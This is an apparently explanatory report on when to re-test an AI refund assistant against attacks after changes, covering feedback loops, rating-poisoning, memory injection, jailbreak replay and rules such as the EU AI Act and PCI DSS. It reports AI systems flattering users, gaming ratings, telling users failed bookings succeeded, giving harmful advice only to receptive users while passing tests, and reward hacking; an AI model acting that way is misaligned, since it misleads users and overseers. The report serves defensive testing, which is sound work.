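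### Expiry without any change to the system

The record also describes the world outside the assistant, and that can change while every file hash stays the same.

A newly published attack is the most obvious thing that can undo a result. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of published prompts to work less well, because providers block the ones that circulate widely, but the idea behind a prompt often works in new wording. A vendor that says it has blocked a published attack may have blocked only one wording of it. When a new refund trick appears, the shop first checks whether it resembles any of the 160 ideas in its logs. If it doesn't, a tester should spend a day adapting the trick to the assistant.

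Cheaper attack tools have a less visible effect. FAR.AI spent $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 using software it already had. An attacker without that software would have to build something similar first. If anyone published an equivalent, breaking Grok 4.5 would immediately become cheaper for such attackers.

A route can also become more valuable to attackers. In the earlier example based on Majumdar and Chavan's model, a thief could make $400 a day, and the shop could remove the profit by stopping thefts within two and a half days. Suppose the $400 came from ten refunds of $40, and the shop starts selling jewellery, which raises the average refund to $100. The thief can now make $1,000 a day, and the shop has to stop thefts within one day. If better tools instead halved the cost of searching for a route, the shop would have a day and a quarter to stop them. In either case, real attackers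 would have reason to spend more than the $5,000 listed on the scoping page.

The shop may miss some of these events, so the record also expires after 90 days. Ninety days is a guess, and a shop in a trade with very active fraudsters should choose a shorter period.

### Ten changes to the refund assistant

The table applies the procedure to version 14. It leaves out the weekly tuning on customer ratings, which raises separate problems. If a partial test shows that any stored attack now works noticeably more often, the shop runs a full test.

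| Change | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New colours in the chat window | None | The assistant receives the same text and has the same powers |
| Fraud threshold lowered from 0.80 to 0.70 | None | The filter blocks everything it blocked before. The shop checks only for delays to honest customers |
| Fraud threshold raised from 0.80 to 0.90 | Partial | Only attempts that score between the two thresholds gain a way through |
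| A sentence asking for a warmer tone | Partial | The model and tools are the same, but the assistant may agree to more requests |
| Notes on customers kept for a year instead of 90 days | Partial | A thief could build up a false history over a longer time than the testers had |
| A new refund trick appears on a forum | Partial | The assistant hasn't changed, but the testers may not have tried this idea |
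| Reasoning level lowered from medium to low | Full | It affects every decision, and studies of other models found large effects |
| A four-bit copy of the model, to save money | Full | Refusals can shift in either direction, and quality checks may not show it |
| The vendor's next base model | Full | Old weaknesses may disappear and new ones appear, so replaying old attacks isn't enough |
| Permission to issue gift cards | Full | It creates routes that nobody has searched, and a thief can resell gift cards easily |

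## Changes to the feedback loop

The weekly tuning is missing from that table because it isn't a single change. Once the shop restarts it, each version of the assistant will learn from customers' ratings of the version before, and customers will then rate the new one. This is a feedback loop, meaning any path by which a system's outputs, or people's reactions to them, alter its later behaviour. The refund assistant could have four:

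| Loop | What enters | What changes | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | Customers' ratings after a chat | The model's weights | Every week |
| Memory | Notes on earlier chats | What the assistant reads before it answers | By the customer's next chat |
| Filter retraining | Blocked chats and reported attacks | The fraud filter | Every night, if the shop adopts it |
| Altered surroundings | Order notes and refunds that the assistant enters | The records it consults later | Within minutes |

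Some companies run the ratings loop much faster than the shop does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor uses people's reactions to its coding model to train a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, the company could produce about 100 new versions during a three-week acceptance test.

### Training on ratings

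Meta has measured what happens when user ratings get more weight in training. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a message, but do so for only about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one model to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot. They kept the weights on the helpfulness and safety rewards at 0.7 and 0.3, varied only the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

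| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking.

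The heart predictor also gave low scores to some valid refusals, since users seldom reward a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of its training data, but this helped little, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. The low scores for refusals matter more to the shop than the goodbyes do, because refusing is often the correct response to a refund request.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

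OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, this case is weaker evidence about ratings than Meta's experiment, where only one weight varied.

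Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good and a small trial with real users went well, but none of the offline tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because the trial users liked it, a decision it now calls wrong.

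The trial had a built-in weakness because OpenAI judges such trials partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this update had trained the model to earn good ones. A model that has learned to please people will do well when similar people rate it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an indirect measure or testers' impressions. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some updates early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term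 feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### Memory and altered surroundings

A system can also change without any training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent that stored its past chats with their ratings and consulted them during new chats. They ran it for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with good ratings.

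Shao and colleagues also trained models on tasks the models had generated themselves, and their safety declined gradually. A few early checks might reveal a gradual decline, but the service agent would have passed every check up to round 50. In a wider set of cases, telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%. With no memory, the rate was zero. The refund assistant's notes cover one customer at a time, so a single lucky refund shouldn't affect other customers, but it could affect that customer's next 90 days of requests.

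The fourth loop runs through the records that the assistant both writes and reads. If a customer reports a lost parcel and the assistant enters "parcel lost" in the order notes, a week later it may read its own note as confirmation that the parcel was lost. *OpenART* (2026), which tests AI agents in environments that it alters, describes a similar failure called "safety-checkpoint expiry", in which an earlier state passes a check and nobody repeats the check when equivalent risky content appears in a trusted place.

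Such failures can take a long time to appear. Across 10,000 runs, the agents took a median of 37 actions between first reading altered material and first doing something unsafe. In three quarters of the runs the gap was at least 20 actions, so a tester who stopped watching sooner would usually have seen nothing wrong.

### Attacks through the loop

A dishonest customer can deliberately use these loops to change a model's behaviour. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could do this for everybody using only prompts and ratings. In one experiment, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which a small model chose a false news item from 34% to 73%. Success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, so extra honest ratings did little to dilute them. The attack barely changed the model's scores on a general knowledge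 test.

The effect was usually weaker when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing between two. When half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. But after 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious, it wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model can already do is easier than teaching it a new claim. If so, the shop is at greater risk, because its assistant already knows how to pay refunds. If replacement accounts cost $10 and each leaves one rating, 100 false ratings would cost $1,000, well within the attackers' $5,000 budget on the scoping page. The number needed against a larger model could be quite different.

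Attacks can also enter through an agent's memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one malicious instruction in material that an agent read during a task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Across 155 task sequences, all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Sometimes the agent later retrieved the original entry. In other cases it had copied the instruction into new entries, so deleting the original wouldn't have been enough. Yang and colleagues count only what the agent does in sessions after the one where it first reads the instruction, and a test limited to single chats can't measure that.

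Retraining the filter has a similar weakness if the owner doesn't check the reports. Someone could report many harmless chats as fraud and so train the filter to block honest customers, and the shop might then loosen it for everyone.

### Testing several updates in a row

A frozen copy receives no ratings, so attacking it can't show how tuning on ratings will change the next version. Running the same tests on each new version helps, but it can miss a change that affects only a few people.

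*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by repeating the cycle. Simulated users chatted with a small safety-trained model and rated it, the researchers trained it on the ratings, and the next round began with the new version. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model badly when it admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

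In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice only to them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harm. The users were simulated and the models were small, so the study shows that this can happen, but not how often.

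The shop's own test set has the same limitation. If 2% of its customers reward improper refunds, a typical sample of 500 requests contains about ten from that group. An assistant that overpaid half of them would make errors on five requests, or 1% of the sample, which is unlikely to cause alarm.

To test the loop, the shop gives a copy of version 14 its normal tuning process and a dummy payment account, then repeats these steps:

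1. Simulated customers chat with the assistant. Most are honest, some honestly ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, and a few are thieves.
2. They rate the chats. The shop bases the ratings on old ones from real customers with similar requests and outcomes.
3. The tuning process produces the next version exactly as it would on the live system.
4. The shop replays stored attacks and legitimate requests on the new version, and reports the results separately for each kind of customer.

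The record lasts 90 days, so the shop runs 12 updates, about as many as would occur in that time. It runs the simulation several times because the random seed can affect the result. In some runs, red team members leave the false ratings that the scoping page excluded.

Simulated customers are the weak part of this test. Jackson and colleagues prefer real users for that reason, and argue that reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure) is easier to catch in live use because users notice bad work. At Cursor, for example, the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since its reward didn't penalise code it never wrote. Cursor was already testing every version before release, but it found this problem through monitoring and then corrected the reward. The argument is weaker for refunds, since a customer who receives $200 by mistake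 is unlikely to complain. The shop needs to check a sample of live refunds against its policy, whatever the customers thought of them.

### Daily repairs and a fixed version

Frequent updates help when they close known routes past the filter. But if the shop repairs its filter every night, customers never use quite the same system that a three-week test covers. If the shop freezes the live filter instead, a thief who finds a route on the first day can use it for three weeks. The shop could handle this in three ways, and each leaves a different gap.

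The first is to test the repair process. Clymer and colleagues note that an ordinary red-team exercise shows little about their imaginary developer's 24-hour repairs, because testers who find a jailbreak may get every answer they need before the next repair. In deployment, someone working on a weapon could use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also runs a repair whenever a tester has obtained as many answers as that person could use in a day. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer makes several variations of each one found and gives them to different testers, to get more chances to see whether repairs work. For refunds, the shop would count the money lost before the repair, because a thief can use every payout immediately.

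Majumdar and Chavan's proof requires each repair to preserve earlier protection, and a good record of repairs doesn't guarantee that the next one will. The shop can reduce this risk by limiting overnight repairs to rules that send more refunds to staff, since a stricter filter needs little retesting. The shop would test a retrained filter before using it.

Another approach is to limit how far an update may move the assistant's behaviour. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift between versions t and t + 1:

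drift = share of requests for which version t + 1 chooses a different outcome from version t

Suppose version 15 changes 20 of the shop's 500 stored decisions, granting ten refunds that version 14 rightly refused and refusing ten that it wrongly granted. Accuracy stays the same, but the drift is 4%, and somebody should read those 20 cases. The measure doesn't include changes within an outcome, so a $40 refund that becomes $200 still counts as "refund". Some of the measured drift can also be noise, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends finding out how much of the apparent drift is noise, and reports that asking more questions improves precision more than using a better automated grader. The shop can estimate the noise by running version 14 twice on the same requests and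 counting the decisions that differ.

A limit on each update also has to compare the new version with the one that passed the test, not just with last week's. The best route against version 14 worked 55% of the time. If each update multiplied the odds of success by 1.2, the rate would climb like this:

| Updates since version 14 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the route | 55% | 59% | 64% | 68% | 72% | 75% |

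No step raises the success rate by more than five percentage points, a change that 20 trials could easily miss. Yet after five weeks, the route succeeds often enough to reach the failure threshold. Limits built into training also have gaps. The goodbyes appeared in Meta's chatbot even though Han and colleagues penalised it for moving too far from the original model.

Testing at fixed intervals doesn't rely on assumptions about how the system changes, so it can catch a sudden collapse like the one in Shao and colleagues' experiment, but only after it has happened. With the daily limit of $2,000 on automatic refunds, a route that opened just after a test could cost the shop $14,000 before the next weekly test, or $60,000 before the next monthly one.

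The shop combines all three. It tests the tuning process before restarting it, holds any update that drifts too far from version 14, and replays stored attacks every week. The acceptance record can then cover version 14 and any later version this process produces within the drift limit. EU law makes a similar allowance for some systems that keep learning, if the provider has planned the changes and had them assessed in advance.

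### Counting refund ratings twice

Before the tuning restarts, a manager proposes counting every rating of a refund chat twice, because refunds are the assistant's most important job. If 300 of the week's 1,000 ratings come from refund chats, counting them twice raises their share of the total weight from 30% to 46% (600 out of 1,300).

This is a material change, but comparing hashes would not detect it, because no file in version 14 changes on the day the shop makes it. The new rule gives more weight to the ratings that most favour overpaying. It also makes the attack cheaper. If counting one rating twice has the same effect as two ratings, an attacker needs 50 false ratings instead of 100, and the cost falls to $500.

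The shop can't estimate the effect by doubling whatever it saw before. At Meta, tripling the weight on hearts quadrupled the loss in helpfulness. The following need testing again:

- The tuning process, over 12 simulated updates, with refund ratings counted once and then twice from the same starting version. The shop hasn't tested the ordinary tuning either, and the comparison shows how much of any drift comes from the double counting.
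- False ratings, now that the assistant will learn from them.
- The last version from each simulation, with the stored attacks and a fresh search. The route that worked 11 times in 20 comes first.
- Staff approval for one kind of refund. Customers may rate an instant payment more highly than one that waits for staff, so the assistant could learn to describe the same refund as a different kind. When Williams and colleagues filtered lies out of the training data for their booking model, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.
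- Legitimate refunds, in case the assistant has become worse at granting them.

The $2,000 limit and the off switch don't need another test, because they operate in the payment system and the ratings don't reach them.

The manager could get most of the intended benefit more safely by changing how the ratings affect the tuning. For each refund chat, a program would compare the payment with the policy and the order records before the rating was used. A high rating for an improper refund would then count against the assistant's answer, and a low rating for a correct refusal wouldn't count at all. The shop would still have to run the simulation, since the assistant might find some other way to please people who want money they aren't owed.

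## Laws, standards and company policies that require a new test

The shop's managers decided that counting refund ratings twice called for a new test. If they had decided otherwise, nobody outside the shop would have known. In some industries, regulators or trade bodies make this decision instead of the owner. Some require tests at fixed intervals, some require a test after a defined change, and some approve a range of changes in advance.

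Few AI rules would bind the shop, because it doesn't develop advanced models and refunds aren't among the uses that EU law treats as high-risk. But its vendor may have to follow several of these rules, and the shop can borrow ideas from the rest.

### Tests at fixed intervals

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required some banks and other financial firms, chosen by regulators, to undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. The testers study who might attack the firm and how, then imitate those attacks on its live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a few of the firm's staff know about the test. Afterwards, the firm gives the authorities a plan for fixing the problems the testers found. The authorities confirm that the firm carried out the test properly, but they don't give the firm a pass or fail.

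The test takes place on schedule whether or not anyone has noticed a change. Because the testers attack live systems, the test can also expose faulty connections between parts.

But three years is a long time for a system that changes every week. If a route opens at a random time between two tests, it stays open for half the interval on average before the next test. The table shows how much the shop could lose if a thief took the full $2,000 limit every day and nobody noticed.

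| Interval between tests | Weekly versions in that time | Average loss before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 156 | $1,095,000 |
| One year | 52 | $365,000 |
| Six months | 26 | $182,500 |

### Tests after a defined change

Version 4.0.1 (2024) of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. Significant changes include new software in the systems that handle card data and new paths for that data. If the testers find an exploitable weakness, the business must fix it and test again to confirm the repair.

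The yearly test catches gradual change, and the extra tests keep a major upgrade from going eleven months untested. The list of changes that require an extra test transfers less well to AI, because it mostly describes equipment, suppliers and data flows. A new model would probably count as new software, but an added sentence in the system instructions might not, even though xAI blamed a few such lines for Grok's antisemitic posts.

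Under Common Criteria, the certification scheme for IT products, a developer who changes a certified product writes an impact analysis describing each change and its effect on security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a new evaluation. A major change needs a re-evaluation, though evaluators can reuse earlier results that still apply. Extending a certificate doesn't show that the product resists attacks invented since the original evaluation.

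This procedure saves a lot of repeated work when engineers can trace a change through a program. If they changed only the printing menu, they can often show that the password check still runs the same code. They can't show the equivalent for a retrained model, because one training run may adjust every weight and even the random seed can affect refusals, so even a careful impact analysis would involve guesswork.

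### Substantial modifications under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. This assessment checks a system against the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current user. Under *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change, such as a different software architecture, may affect its compliance.

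These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the paragraph on substantial modifications.

The amendment also clarified that providers of systems already on the market by those dates have to follow the high-risk rules only once they significantly change the system's design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone, even when changing them would make them safer. For example, if a recruiting tool obeys instructions that applicants hide in their CVs and only a redesign would stop it, the redesign would bring the whole tool under the new rules.

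It can be hard to tell whether a modification is substantial. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer later also uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that evaluates applicants' videos. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

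Schnurr finds four smaller changes harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift how well the system works for different groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

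Any of these could change who gets an interview. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question when Schnurr's paper appeared in June 2026.

A provider could also complete a new conformity assessment without hiring a red team. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves. The Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against people who try to exploit their weaknesses, but it sets no attack budget or pass mark.

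### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get future changes approved together with the device. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

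For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. Under the plan, the maker could release each new version only if it still found 95% of the fractures in 2,000 X-rays that doctors had already labelled. The FDA would review the plan once, and patients would get improvements sooner.

The approach depends on a test that stays fair from one version to the next. Some of the refund assistant's inputs come from dishonest customers looking for weaknesses, unlike the X-rays given to the program. A plan for a system that people will attack therefore needs some new attacks among its tests.

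EU law has a similar exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system don't count as a substantial modification if its provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation. If the refund assistant were a high-risk system, the shop could try to cover its weekly tuning under this exception by documenting the process, the simulated updates and the limit on drift. Counting refund ratings twice would fall outside the exception, because nobody had assessed that rule.

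The vendor's next base model would be harder to cover under the original assessment, since replacing a model isn't the same as a system learning from use. The shop would have to argue that the assessment had anticipated the replacement. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. If they define it narrowly, they may soon need another one, but if they define it very broadly, such as "we may install better models", they would be asking for approval of systems that don't exist yet.

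Approving changes to one system can also leave the systems that depend on it untested with those changes. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarms on the ward. Low-risk patients get looser alarm limits, which reduces false alarms. The risk program's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm program's maker tested it with the old estimates, so it may now work worse even though nobody has changed it.

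The shop could have the same problem with its fraud filter. If the filter's supplier recalibrated the scores, a suspicious claim that used to score 0.85 might score 0.75. The shop's threshold would still be 0.80, so the payment would go through.

### The EU code for the most advanced models

The vendor's model may fall under separate EU rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for the few developers whose models could pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

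Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the law, which binds them whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission has been able to enforce the law since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

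Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the model's risks. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is much the same idea as the premises in the shop's acceptance record. The signatory has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives five examples:

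1. One of the listed conditions has come true.
2. The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through more training, "access to additional tools" or more computation per answer.
3. People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or test methods have materially improved.

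If a developer deliberately makes a change that triggers an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the changed model. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply. Developers must also update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model they have already assessed.

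These assessments cover safeguards as well as capabilities. The more a developer's case for release depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them against attacks, including jailbreaking. A light test of the filters may be enough if the developer argues that its model has too little biological knowledge to be dangerous, but it needs a much harder test if it argues that the filters make a model with that knowledge safe.

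The code is less specific about the attackers. For model theft, it describes a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it gives no such figures for jailbreaking. Developers must instead make their tests match the abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios, so a developer who assumes weak attackers can justify a weak test.

The exemption for similarly safe models also has a gap. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different danger, score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk), and have no known differences likely to make it materially more dangerous. Weaker safeguards would count as such a difference only if the developer knew about them, and the developer might not find out without attacking the new model.

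### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified".

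SB 53 requires developers to publish information when they make these changes, but it does not prescribe a test. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law omits the yearly outside audits that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required. The legislature says in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that it intends to create more transparency. Another California rule has a similar trigger but covers only training data. According to CalMatters, developers must publish information about that data before they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one.

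However, SB 53 could lead to new tests indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. If a company promises in its framework to run a new evaluation after a certain kind of change, that promise therefore has legal force in California, which also gives the company a reason to promise less.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the amended version also requires a published report for new and substantially modified models.

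Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so these duties stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

### Promises by three AI companies

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The triggers for a new test in these frameworks range from fixed numbers to the company's own judgement.

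In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the September 2025 version of its framework, the company instead planned to assess the first public release of each frontier model, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

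Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, a model might need a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The February 2026 version puts more weight on regular risk reports. Anthropic planned to publish one every three to six months, covering both its models' capabilities and its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing one, such as significant new features that mean OpenAI's earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. This is the most useful of the three for an owner whose model stays the same while its surroundings change.

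A number is easier for outsiders to check than a word such as "meaningful", and harder for a company to reinterpret shortly before a launch. But compute only measures how much a model may have learned, so effective compute wouldn't change if engineers loosened a filter.

### A new tool for an unchanged model

Suppose the vendor lets its frontier model buy things on websites, without changing the model's weights. The table shows how each rule applies to this change, treating the older standards as if they covered AI models.

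| Rule | New test before release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU tests of financial firms | No | The tool can wait for the next scheduled test |
| Payment-card standard | Yes, if the tool handles card data | It adds software and a new path for the data |
| Common Criteria | Probably | It is hard to call a new power to spend money a minor change |
| FDA change plan | Yes, unless the approved plan includes the tool | The manufacturer has permission only for the changes it described |
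| EU AI Act, for a high-risk system | Depends on the first assessment | The tool matters if it was unplanned and affects compliance or the system's purpose |
| EU code for advanced models | Yes, if the tool materially undermines the case for release | The developer must finish a full assessment first |
| California's SB 53 | Not by itself | The developer owes at most a report, and could argue that the model is unmodified |
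| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes, if the capability is meaningful | The company decides what is meaningful |
| Anthropic's compute trigger, 2025 | No | Effective compute hasn't changed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, if the old reports no longer fit | A significant new feature can count as a change in deployment |

Much of the disagreement over when to test again arises because the rules define what is being tested differently. If a developer gives a model tools without retraining it, a rule that looks only at training registers no change, while one that looks at what the system can do registers a large change. Experiments support the second view, because models with tools carried out requests that they had refused in conversation.

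The EU AI Act fits this case poorly because a general-purpose assistant that nobody sells for a high-risk use has no conformity assessment to compare the new version with. Schnurr adds that an assistant with tools might start contributing to a high-risk task, such as sorting job applicants, even though nobody deployed it for that. The Act makes a company responsible as a provider when it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but here the purpose would emerge from the assistant's own behaviour. Schnurr suggests that regulators may need to give further guidance on who would then be responsible.

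Even the strictest answer in the table wouldn't protect the shop. The vendor could complete a full assessment under the EU code, correctly conclude that the tool adds no systemic risk, and release it. Later the same day, the refund assistant might be able to order goods that no tester had tried to obtain.

Under the amended EU AI Act, if a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, that provider must supply the company with technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing where relevant. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses beforehand.

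The refund assistant isn't high-risk, so the shop has to negotiate similar terms itself. The shop's contract requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice of any new tool, new model or filter change, and to keep the old version available during that time. New tools stay off until the shop turns them on.

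## How much to test again after a change

The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a change, so the shop has time to test it. But another full test would cost about $35,000, and the shop set aside only $15,000 for repeat tests. It has to divide that money between rerunning known attacks and looking for new ones.

The known attacks make up a regression set, which the shop stores and replays after each change to check whether any of them work again. In a fresh search, people look for new attacks and may try anything. Replaying takes little work because nobody has to think of an attack, but it can't find attacks that aren't in the set.

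### What a clean replay shows

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks and searched for new ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the replay revealed no material weakening. Neither cyber jailbreaks previously reported by testers nor systematic variations on established attacks produced qualifying exploits on a benchmark. Searches for new techniques then found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. If OpenAI had stopped after the replay and the variations, it would have had a clean result and missed these additional jailbreaks.

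If an attack fails when it is run again after the owner has repaired the system against it, that shows mainly that the repair works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the best universal jailbreak from an automated search at first let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and none after further repairs. Yet UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, and UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

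Training on old attacks can also protect against some new ones. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter trained alongside an attacker that kept inventing strategies. As the pool of strategies grew from 50 to 200, the success rate of attack families left out of the training fell from 54% to 26%. Replaying the attacks used in training couldn't have revealed that about a quarter of the left-out attacks still worked.

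Old attacks may also fail on a new version because they suited the old one. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacks from an early run of OpenAI's automated attacker didn't always transfer well to other models. An attack's score may also drop because of how the attack was selected. An idea that works one time in four has a 26% chance of passing the shop's screen, which requires at least two successes in four trials. If the shop stores every idea that passes, this one would be stored with a score of at least 50% but would average 25% when replayed against the same version. The shop should therefore replay its attacks on both versions instead of comparing the new version's results with old scores.

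Fixed attacks can give misleading results even when nobody has trained the system on them. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried well-known ways of disguising a request on two Claude models, with about 47,000 attempts on each. These attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An automated attacker that rewrote its messages after seeing the model's replies succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the harmful requests. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the automated attacker could send several messages per request, but a real attacker can do the same.

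### Keeping some attacks secret

The shop can make its regression set more informative by hiding part of it from the engineers who repair and tune the assistant. OpenAI did something similar with its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, taking half the prompts from an attacking system it hadn't used to generate training data.

The shop should hide whole families of attacks, because if the engineers have seen nine versions of a story about a damaged parcel, a secret tenth version tests little that is new. The shop sorts the 160 ideas from the first test into families, picks a quarter of the families at random, and gives them to the outside fraud examiner. If a later version blocks 95% of the open attacks but only 70% of the secret ones, its defences probably fit the known attacks too closely.

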